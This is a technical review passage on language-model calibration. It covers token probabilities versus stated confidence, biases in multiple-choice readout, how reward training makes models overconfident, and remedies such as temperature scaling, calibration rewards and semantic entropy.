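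The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the strings $s$ that express the same meaning $m$ in reply to a question $x$:

$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{s \text{ means } m} P(s \mid x)$$

This works for the coin because the list is short. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that researchers rarely know every wording of an answer. Some strings also don't clearly belong to any group. Wagner and Abend ask where "probably heads" should go, and a long answer may describe many events at once. Researchers can avoid listing every string by sampling answers and grouping those, which is how semantic entropy works. Even a perfect sum gives only the probability that the model will answer "heads" in some form, which can be far from the chance of heads if the model is guessing.

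Finding the most probable answer doesn't always require the sum over wordings. Wiegreffe and colleagues show that other wordings can't change the top answer if the probability left over for unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the gap is 0.20 and only 0.10 is left over, so the top answer can't change. For "heads" and "tails" in the table, the gap is 0.05 and 0.35 is left over, so other wordings could change which answer is on top.

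Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which needs no list of synonyms. They divide the probability of an answer $y$ after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

One of their test questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with "puddle" and "whirlpool bath" among the options. Suppose the question raises the probability of "puddle" from 0.0004 to 0.004 and that of "whirlpool bath" from 0.00001 to 0.001. "Puddle" is still the likelier string, but it scores 10 and "whirlpool bath" scores 100, because dividing the new probability by the old one corrects for the rarity of the phrase.

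Holtzman and colleagues tested the score on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. Depending on the model, it came first or tied for first on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets. It didn't consistently win on HellaSwag, ARC Easy or BoolQ. With the largest GPT-3, for example, it got 53.5% on HellaSwag, while the length-normalised log-probability got 77.2%.

Dividing by the prior also penalises answers that are right for many questions. Suppose the question is which American city has the most people. "New York" has a probability of 0.90 after the question and 0.30 after the neutral prompt, so its score is 3. "Houston" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.005, so its score is 8, and the method picks Houston. The scores also aren't probabilities, since they can exceed 1. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the division generally reduced the accuracy of the strongest models they tested. Those models did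 best when the prompt listed the options.

### Letters and positions

Listing the options under letters seems to solve the problem, because "A" and "B" have no synonyms. With one solved example in the prompt, all six models tested by Wiegreffe and colleagues put nearly all their probability on the listed letters. Using letters also introduces a different bias.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied 20 models. They gave one, LLaMA-30B, a thousand questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The right answers were spread evenly across A, B, C and D, but the model chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Moving every right answer to A raised its accuracy on the full test from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

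The model might favour the letter A or whichever option comes first. To separate these two biases, the researchers ran one test with the letters shuffled, so that the first option might be labelled C, and another with the letters removed. With GPT-3.5 on MMLU, shuffling the letters barely changed the bias, while removing them nearly eliminated it. The researchers concluded that the letters were the main cause and that position had a smaller, less regular effect.

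Their correction assumes that a letter's probability is proportional to a preference for the letter multiplied by a preference for the option it stands for. For example, an invented question with two options, Paris and Rome, could be asked with the options in each order.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| A is Paris, B is Rome | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| A is Rome, B is Paris | 0.78 | 0.22 |

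The model picks A both times, so it chooses Paris in the first order and Rome in the second. The odds of A against B are 1.56 in the first order and 3.55 in the second. Swapping the cities inverts the effect of the city preference on these odds but leaves the effect of the letter preference unchanged. Multiplying the two odds cancels the city preference and gives the square of the letter preference, 5.54, whose square root is 2.35. Dividing 1.56 by 2.35 gives odds of 0.66 for Paris, so without the letter bias Paris has a probability of 0.40 and Rome 0.60. To save computation, Zheng and colleagues estimate the letter preference on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and reuse it for the rest.

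They call what remains the model's "true belief" about the option, which goes too far. The correction removes one known distortion, but the result is still the probability of a response, so the difference between guessing and estimating still applies.

Later results are less uniform. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that on legal questions the preference depended mainly on position and only secondarily on the letter. It also warns that shuffling the options doesn't stop a model from recognising the right answer by its wording alone. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), the strongest models no longer showed a measurable preference for the first option on questions about videos, but in 21 of 22 combinations of model and test, the model still tended to avoid the last one. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models can be less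 sensitive to position, but notes that instructions in the prompt don't reliably remove the bias.

### The first token and the written answer

Researchers who use lettered options usually look only at the first token of the reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this suited older models, which followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. But a chatbot may begin its reply with "Sure", or decline to answer.

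*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the option given in the model's full written reply. A trained classifier identified the option in each reply. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 13.2% for the largest, and between 9% and 15% for three Mistral models. The smallest Llama model answered 41.0% of questions correctly in its written replies but only 34.9% by first token. On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch reached 66.2%, much of it because the model refused to answer.

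Even the example answer in a prompt can change which first token is most likely. When the prompt showed the format with "Answer: C", the largest Llama model's most likely first letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

The first token of a reply can also match an option letter by accident. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example "A possible answer could be C". The "A" is an article, but the usual method counts it as choosing option A. They instead start the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token. Across eight open models, this raised average accuracy by between 1.8 and 25.9 points and improved calibration. Gemma-2-9B went from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU without any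 change to its parameters, so its original score was low mostly because of how the researchers had read its answers.

### When the right answer is itself a probability

For most questions, a model that knows the answer should be sure of it, but someone who knows everything relevant about a fair coin should still be unsure how it will land. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten tasks with random outcomes, including tossing a coin, rolling a die and picking a card. They asked for only the result, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that said the coin was fair or the choice random.

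Every reply was a possible outcome, but both models answered "heads" every time, with a probability of almost exactly 1, even when the prompt called the coin fair. The entropy of GPT-4.1's distribution for the fair coin was 0.008 bits, compared with 1 bit for a real fair coin. For the fair die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.92, but its probability on a real fair die is 0.17.

The study is small, with five samples per prompt, and some of the DeepSeek figures look odd. DeepSeek rolled a 4 all ten times, although its average probability for "4" was only 0.3 with the plain prompt and 0.59 with the fair die. At those probabilities, the chance of ten 4s in a row is less than one in a thousand. The GPT-4.1 figures are more coherent, and they are hard to reconcile with reading token probability as a degree of belief about the toss. In follow-up conversations, both models described the correct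 distributions. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports the same gap between stating a distribution and sampling from it.

A high token probability in these tasks means that the model will almost certainly write "heads". Wagner and Abend's account can explain this. If any outcome is an acceptable reply, training a model to give good replies does not push it to spread its probability evenly.

### Asking for the number

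Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state the probability in its answer, which they call *second-order prediction*. For the biased coin, a good reply would be "60% heads". The advantage is that accuracy no longer favours an extreme answer. Suppose developers penalise a stated probability $q$ by its squared distance from the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The average penalty is

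$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it equals 0.24. At $q = 1$, which claims certainty, it is 0.40. A model that aims for accuracy should always guess "heads" when asked to name the outcome, but should say 60% when asked for the probability of heads.

Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though they cite evidence that stated probabilities do better than token probabilities. Listing every possible outcome with its probability is also impractical when the outcomes are long texts.

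A model's words and numbers may also be inconsistent with each other. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) checks this by giving a model a number from 0 to 100, asking for a word or short phrase that describes that probability, and then converting the phrase back into a number. If 70 becomes "likely" and "likely" becomes 80, the model's estimate depends on whether the user asked for a word or a number. Part of this error may be unavoidable, because a model that uses only a few phrases has to use the same phrase for several numbers.

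A more basic objection is that "60%" is also a string. The model generates it by the same process as "heads", and people who write about probabilities favour round numbers and stock phrases. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "60%", 0.3 to "70%" and 0.2 to "90%". It will output 60% most often, but the average of its answers will be 69%. It isn't obvious which of these should count as its estimate.

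Wagner and Abend reply to such objections that the faults lie in the model's knowledge and reasoning, and that ordinary post-training can reduce them. Removing a bias towards "heads" from the token probabilities, by contrast, would require different training data or a different loss. This is a good reason to train models to state probabilities, but researchers still have to test whether the numbers current models state are accurate.

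## Are token probabilities calibrated, and what breaks the calibration?

Training scores a base model only on how well it predicts the next token, not on whether its answers are right. Its probabilities are still well calibrated on many kinds of question, but they usually become less well calibrated when developers turn the model into an assistant.

### Multiple choice and P(True)

Much of the early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study that tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The researchers labelled the options with letters and read the probability of each letter. The largest model was well calibrated across a wide range of subjects, including logic puzzles that were hard for it. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained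 a few solved examples.

The result depended on the format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. This format requires the model to judge whether each of the other options is right, rather than only compare the options with one another.

The researchers then showed the model one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. On a mix of right and wrong answers from existing tests, the largest model was again well calibrated, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This suggested a way to score answers to open questions. The model writes an answer, and the researcher puts it into a new prompt with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability the model assigns to the "True" option is called *P(True)*. It is still a token probability, but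 it avoids the problem of synonyms because it isn't split among different wordings of the same answer.

Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers taken from tests. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Judging its own answers is probably hard for a model partly because its mistakes are strings to which it already gave a fairly high probability. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at separating right from wrong answers when the answers came from smaller models. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially with short answers. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

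Kadavath and colleagues also trained an extra output of the network to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, this output had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. The ability carried over only partly to a story-completion test, where the AUROC was 0.61 and the estimates were uniformly too low. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training raised the AUROC on that test to 0.85.

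In 2023, OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites them as evidence that, in general, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and post-training harms their calibration even when it raises accuracy. The size of the calibration error varies greatly between models. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

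### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

With lettered options, a single token is the whole answer. Calibration is harder to explain for open questions, because the same answer can be worded in many ways and the training loss has no term for meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) proposes a mechanism. The researchers sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if, among the questions where this share is 70%, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

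Suppose that it is right only 60% of the time. Then a simple change would improve the model's predictions: whenever its confidence is 70%, multiply the probability of every string in the largest group by 0.64 and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The group's total falls to 60%, and the relative probabilities of the wordings within it stay the same. The average loss per question falls by

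$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

Training adjusts the parameters to lower this loss, so it should already have made such an easy improvement in a well-trained base model, leaving the model calibrated.

Adjustment is difficult because a model can't change the probability of a whole answer at once. It has to change the probability of each token as it writes, starting with the first. In an invented example, a model asked "What is the capital of France?" begins with "It's" or "The", each with a probability of 0.5. It goes on to name Paris 90% of the time after "It's" and 50% of the time after "The", or 70% overall. To change that 70%, it has to change the probabilities of the opening, of the tokens that follow, or both.

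| First token | Chance of ending in "Paris" | Old probability | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

To lower the total for Paris to 60%, the model has to adjust the later tokens and also make "It's" less likely than before, because "It's" leads to Paris more often. It can do this only if its hidden states already contain a forecast of which answer it will give. The forecast only has to match the model's own output, even if that output is wrong about France.

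Nakkiran and colleagues' argument has three steps, and they fully prove only the first, that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. The second step is an assumption that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. An earlier theorem about somewhat larger networks partly supports this. The third step is that the adjustment is easy to learn whenever the model can predict the meaning of its own answer. For this step, they prove only that a small circuit could compute the adjusted token probabilities from those predictions. This shows that a network could represent the adjustment, but not that training would produce it.

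The mechanism also assumes that the questions resemble the training text and that writers mostly answer them correctly. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect that a model could be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a test built from common human misconceptions. The theory explains how probabilities that only forecast text can also be calibrated about the world.

### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five solved examples and asked for the answer as a word or phrase, a full sentence, or written reasoning followed by an answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1.

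Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the two studies measured different things. A small model that often gets open questions wrong can still be calibrated if its answers to those questions vary widely.

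One comparison covered three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised tuning, which trains the model to predict the text of sample dialogues. The third had then gone through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the one people preferred relative to the other. The first two versions were fairly well calibrated, and the third was significantly worse. This fits the theory, since supervised tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one model lineage, and the preference data may have mattered as well as the method.

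Researchers tested more directly whether calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answer. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on did this well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. The test used only one set of maths problems, but it is useful because it predicts calibration without using the correct answers.

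### Why rewards make a model overconfident

The usual reward in training for maths or code is 1 if an automatic checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model for choosing among listed options, points out that the expected reward is the probability the model gives the right option. If the model can't tell which option is right, its best policy is to put all its probability on the most likely one, as in the biased-coin example, so this reward doesn't train it to give accurate probabilities.

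*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B on maths with a correctness reward and testing it on problems from AIME, a hard American competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98 and varied less between answers. Its overconfidence, measured with a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model became more accurate overall, but its confidence rose by more than its accuracy justified.

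Ma and colleagues give a proof that the reward itself leads to this. They state that, unless something in training preserves variety, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. That is slightly too strong, because spreading the probability over several correct responses gets the same reward. But the reward favours removing all probability from incorrect responses, and it gives the model no incentive to keep some probability on other responses when it is unsure.

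The way developers score models adds to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. It also cites a finding that assistants are much more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. The answer is the same in both cases, so the difference in confidence can't reflect evidence about it.

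Other work finds the same overconfidence in other models. *DiCal* (2026) finds that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B is well calibrated on MMLU, while its post-trained versions are significantly overconfident. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes the calibration of four open models after preference training as notably poor, but it chose them partly for their poor calibration, which it aimed to repair.

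### What reasoning does to the number

Even without any change to the parameters, reasoning changes what an answer's probability means. If a model writes a line of reasoning $r$ before it answers a question $x$, the token probability of the answer $a$ is $P(a \mid x, r)$. The probability that the model gives that answer over all the reasoning it might have written is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

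Suppose a model's reasoning concludes B in 70% of runs and C in 30%, and the model then writes whichever answer it reached with a probability of 0.99. A researcher who looks at one run will see B or C at 0.99, but over many runs the model will answer B about 70% of the time. The uncertainty is in which conclusion the reasoning reaches, so the answer token's probability in a single run doesn't show it.

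Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested this on three released Qwen3 models in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026). They sampled 64 responses to each question in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and to each prompt in a set that the models had to classify as safe or unsafe. In 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and the test, the model gave its answer token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right.

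Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written about another question, chosen because it led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability very close to 1. The borrowed reasoning wasn't about the question, so the probability can hardly have measured how well the answer fitted the question. They conclude that the answer token merely extracts the conclusion of the reasoning. The largest of these models has only 8 billion parameters, so the result may be weaker in larger ones.

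Sampling many responses and counting the answers captures uncertainty that the answer token's probability misses, but it doesn't make the model calibrated. In tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, base models that reasoned about maths problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. For example, if that answer is right 98% of the time but averages 70% of the samples, confidence is 28 points below accuracy. Their theory predicts that calibration can fail here because the model can't predict its answer before working it out. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems.

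The effect of reasoning is easy to confuse with the effect of reinforcement learning. Yaldiz and colleagues compared two ways of training the same models. These are their results for the largest model on CommonsenseQA.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 80.5 | 16.8 |
| Supervised tuning | 81.3 | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8 | 14.8 |
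| Reinforcement learning with a correction to the answer token | 82.4 | 10.6 |

The released model was already overconfident, so reinforcement learning didn't cause this model's overconfidence. Its ECE fell slightly during that training, but the researchers attribute most of the fall to higher accuracy. A model that gives every answer a probability of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate, so its ECE falls whenever its accuracy rises. The version with supervised tuning looks far better calibrated, but it answered immediately, while the reinforcement-learning version reasoned first. Some of the difference may come from the reasoning.

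The correction in the last row trains the answer token separately. After a right answer, training pushes the token's probability towards 1, and after a wrong one, it pushes the probabilities towards an equal split among the options. The token still repeats the conclusion, but the model also learns to give it a lower probability when the conclusion is of a kind that tends to be wrong.

### Temperature scaling

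The cheapest repair needs no further training. *Temperature scaling* changes only the temperature $T$. As *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains, users usually set it by hand to vary the text, whereas here the researcher fits it to a set of questions with known answers. The usual choice is the value that gives those answers the lowest loss:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \; -\sum_n \log \mathrm{softmax}(z_n/T)_{y_n}$$

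Here $z_n$ holds the logits for question $n$, and $y_n$ is the correct answer. An overconfident model needs a $T$ above 1. For example, with two options and $T = 2.5$, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.83. The option with the highest logit remains the most probable, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change.

Kadavath and colleagues tried adjusting the temperature of an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its calibration looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three tests. This suggests that the training had mostly sharpened the probabilities without destroying the information in them. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a single temperature couldn't repair.

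Two features of temperature scaling make such limits likely. One temperature applies to every question, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about law and underconfident about chemistry. It also relies on the model already giving right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. If right answers mostly have a probability of 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.99, a high temperature will spread them apart. If both have the same mix of probabilities, the best temperature can only match average confidence to average accuracy.

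With more than two options, temperature can change which of two questions has the more confident answer. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.70 on one question, with 0.10 for each of the other three options. On another question the top option has 0.68, and one other option has nearly all the rest. At a temperature of 2.5, the 0.70 falls to 0.42 and the 0.68 to 0.57. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of options within a question, but it can raise or lower the AUROC over a set of questions.

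### Rewarding calibration

Another approach is to change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer, and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the squared penalty from the biased-coin example, or *Brier score*. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best average score.

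Damani and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. A model that gives a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero avoids the penalty, but its reward is also zero.

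If the scoring rule uses a logarithmic penalty, a model trained on it would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever it was very unsure. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, even if the model states that 50% confidence exactly. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

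| Training and score | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets AUROC | Other sets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, answer-token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The new reward removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point (62.1% against 63.0%). The task may have made this easier than usual, because the researchers had removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model could learn to lower its confidence whenever evidence was missing. On the other sets, the model's ECE of 0.21 was a big improvement, but the model was still far from calibrated.

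The middle row qualifies the finding that an answer token only extracts a conclusion. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities were far too high, but they still ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the confidence trained for the purpose. Rescaling could in principle make good use of that ranking, but the ranking is fragile. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths with an ordinary correctness reward. The answer's token probability had an AUROC of 0.76 on maths tests, but only 0.50, which is chance, on general reasoning and factual questions.

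Lee and Lee also asked the model to state its confidence in its reasoning and in its answer, and used the first to restrain the second. On unfamiliar kinds of question, their method lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B to 0.17, against 0.22 for the reward of Damani and colleagues. Accuracy on maths stayed within half a point of ordinary training. It fell further for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, from 59.5% with a correctness reward to 56.7% with Lee and Lee's method and 52.1% with the reward of Damani and colleagues.

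This is compatible with the proof that the calibration term does not reduce accuracy, because the proof concerns the best possible policy, while Ma and colleagues analyse the training steps towards it. They consider a model that is overconfident but whose more confident responses are also more often right. Training can lower its average confidence by making the confident responses less likely, but this also lowers accuracy. They therefore reward the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. With this separation, Qwen3-8B matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning on five maths benchmarks, and its ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

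*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) argues that the calibration reward used by Ma and colleagues isn't a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy instead of the squared gap. Suppose an answer is right 60% of the time and the reward compares the stated confidence with single outcomes. The average absolute gap is then 0.48 for a stated confidence of 60% but only 0.40 for 100%, so overstating confidence earns more reward. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem by also comparing the confidence with the share of right answers in a group of samples, which would be close to 60% in this example.

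A more stubborn problem is that models output only a few different confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that stated confidences cluster on a few high values before training. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples, so a model that almost never outputs "30%" has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. Training then shifts probability among the common values until average confidence roughly matches accuracy. ECE falls, but the model still has trouble giving hard questions a lower confidence than easy ones.

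Researchers can avoid stated numbers altogether by scoring the option probabilities themselves. *SanSi* samples an option $a$ and gives a reward of $c_a - p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise, and $p_a$ is the probability the model gave it. A confident right answer thus earns little, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. On average, the training step for this reward is

$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a - p_a)\,\nabla \log p_a = \sum_a (c_a - p_a)\,\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla \sum_a (p_a - c_a)^2$$

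so training lowers the Brier score of the whole distribution. In three training runs, the ECE was 0.064 to 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for supervised training, and accuracy was about the same. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) adds that sampling is unnecessary when the right option is known, since a developer can then apply the scoring rule directly. These results concern models that pick from a list. They show that reinforcement learning can produce calibrated token probabilities if the reward asks for them.

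### Rewarding confidence

Some developers have done the reverse and used a model's own confidence as the reward, because this needs no answer key. One method samples several answers and rewards those that agree with the majority. Others reward high probability for the response or low entropy at each token. All of these methods rely on the assumption that confident answers tend to be right.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why such rewards mostly sharpen the model's existing preferences among answers. With a majority reward, the best policy after one round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Actual training moves only part of the way in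 each round, but they prove that, as long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is right.

They then trained a small Qwen3 base model on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, the majority reward worked at least as well as a reward based on an answer key. This makes sense if the majority answer is usually right, because training makes single answers agree with it more often. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

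The type of collapse depended on how the reward measured confidence. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Majority voting and a reward based on how far each token distribution was from uniform both degraded more slowly.

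In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, the model kept its preferred answer, right or wrong, and only became more confident in it. In the other three, it switched, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The two problems that switched to right could also be corrected by training on other problems, even when the rewarded answers to those were mostly wrong. The method can therefore raise accuracy where confidence and correctness already agree. But it also raises the probability of the wrong answers the model prefers, so after such training a high token probability is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

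## Can uncertainty about meaning be separated from uncertainty about wording?

If a model answers a question with "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half, the entropy over its answers is 0.69 nats, although it names the same city every time. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy over the meanings of sampled answers instead of their wordings, and here it is zero. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure.

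### Grouping answers by meaning

To compute semantic entropy, a researcher samples several answers to the same question, usually about ten, and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the other way round, so these two go in different groups. A second language model judges entailment. Its input includes the question, because a one-word answer like "Paris" is a full claim only when read with a question such as "What is the capital of France?" When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, the automatic judgements were right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage.

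The probability of a meaning $m$ is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings, and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_m P(m \mid x)\,\log P(m \mid x)$$

A simpler version, called discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of sampled answers in each group and needs no token probabilities. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to a question about where a painter was born:

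| Meaning | Answers | Share | Contribution to entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Lyon | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

No two answers have the same wording, so each wording has a share of 0.1 and the entropy over wordings is log 10, or 2.30 nats. The difference, 1.40 nats, is exactly the average entropy of the wordings within each group, weighted by the group's share. Once the answers are in groups, uncertainty about meaning and uncertainty about wording therefore add up to the total. (The calibration tests by Nakkiran and colleagues used only the largest share, 0.6 here.)

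Ten answers is a small sample, and *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) explains that the simple entropy estimate is too low on average because it misses meanings that never came up. A standard estimate of the total probability of those missing meanings is the share of answers whose meaning appeared only once. Here only "Rome" appeared once, which suggests a 10% chance that an eleventh answer would name a new city. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its true entropy is 0.33 nats, but there is a 35% chance that all ten samples will agree and the estimate will be zero.

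### Does it find more errors than cheaper scores?

The best-known test is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It aimed to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The researchers tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school maths problems. The models answered each question in a sentence, without any source text.

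| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings, length-normalised | 0.691 |
| Probe trained on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

The discrete version did about as well as the full one. The models tested are now old, and the comparison left out some alternatives that need little compute. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) argues that a single answer is enough, and measures uncertainty by the negative log-probability of the most likely answer. Finding that answer exactly would take a huge search, so the model instead picks the most probable token at each step. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes this shortcut as very effective in practice, and it takes about a tenth as much compute as sampling ten answers.

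Later comparisons have found no consistently best method. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a review with its own tests on two small open models and GPT-5.2, found that no type of score was best at both calibration and ranking. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested two compressed models with three billion parameters each on trivia. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.691 on Llama and 0.892 on Qwen, a length-normalised token margin had 0.718 and 0.887, and a measure of how many words the sampled answers shared had 0.836 and 0.873. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking of methods reverses between the models, but their data can't support this, because only 12 of Llama's 200 answers and 5 of Qwen's counted as right and the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

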